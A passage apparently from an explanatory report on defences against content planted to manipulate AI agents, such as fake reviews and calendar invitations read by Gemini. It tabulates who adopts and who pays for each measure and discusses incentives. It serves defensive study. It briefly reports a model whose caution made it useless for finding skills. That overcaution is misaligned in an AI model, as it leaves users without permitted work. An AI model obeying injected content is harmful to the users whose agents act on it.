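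### Who pays for each measure

| Measure | Who has to adopt it | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase requirement for reviews | Shops and booking sites | Honest customers who bought elsewhere |
| Known-senders setting | Calendar provider, employer or user | New contacts, and users who miss their invitations |
| Ranking by reputation | Search engines | New, honest websites |
| Keeping a page's structure | Agent's developer | The developer, in computing for longer inputs |
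| Keeping sites apart | Browser's developer | Users whose tasks span several sites |
| Confirmation of sensitive actions | Agent's developer | Users, in time and attention |
| Training models to resist | Model's developer | The developer, and users if the model becomes too cautious |

The last cost can be substantial, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed when its caution made it useless for finding OpenClaw skills.

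The company that could adopt a measure often gains little from it. A booking site that requires a purchase before a review loses some reviews, while part of the benefit goes to users of other companies' agents. The developers of those agents can't impose the requirement, so they have to rely on conversion, training and limits on what the agent can do.

Google has fewer excuses for calendar invitations, because it runs both the calendar and Gemini, the assistant that reads it. It can restrict who may add an event and what Gemini may do after reading one, yet its new administrator control still defaults to "From everyone".
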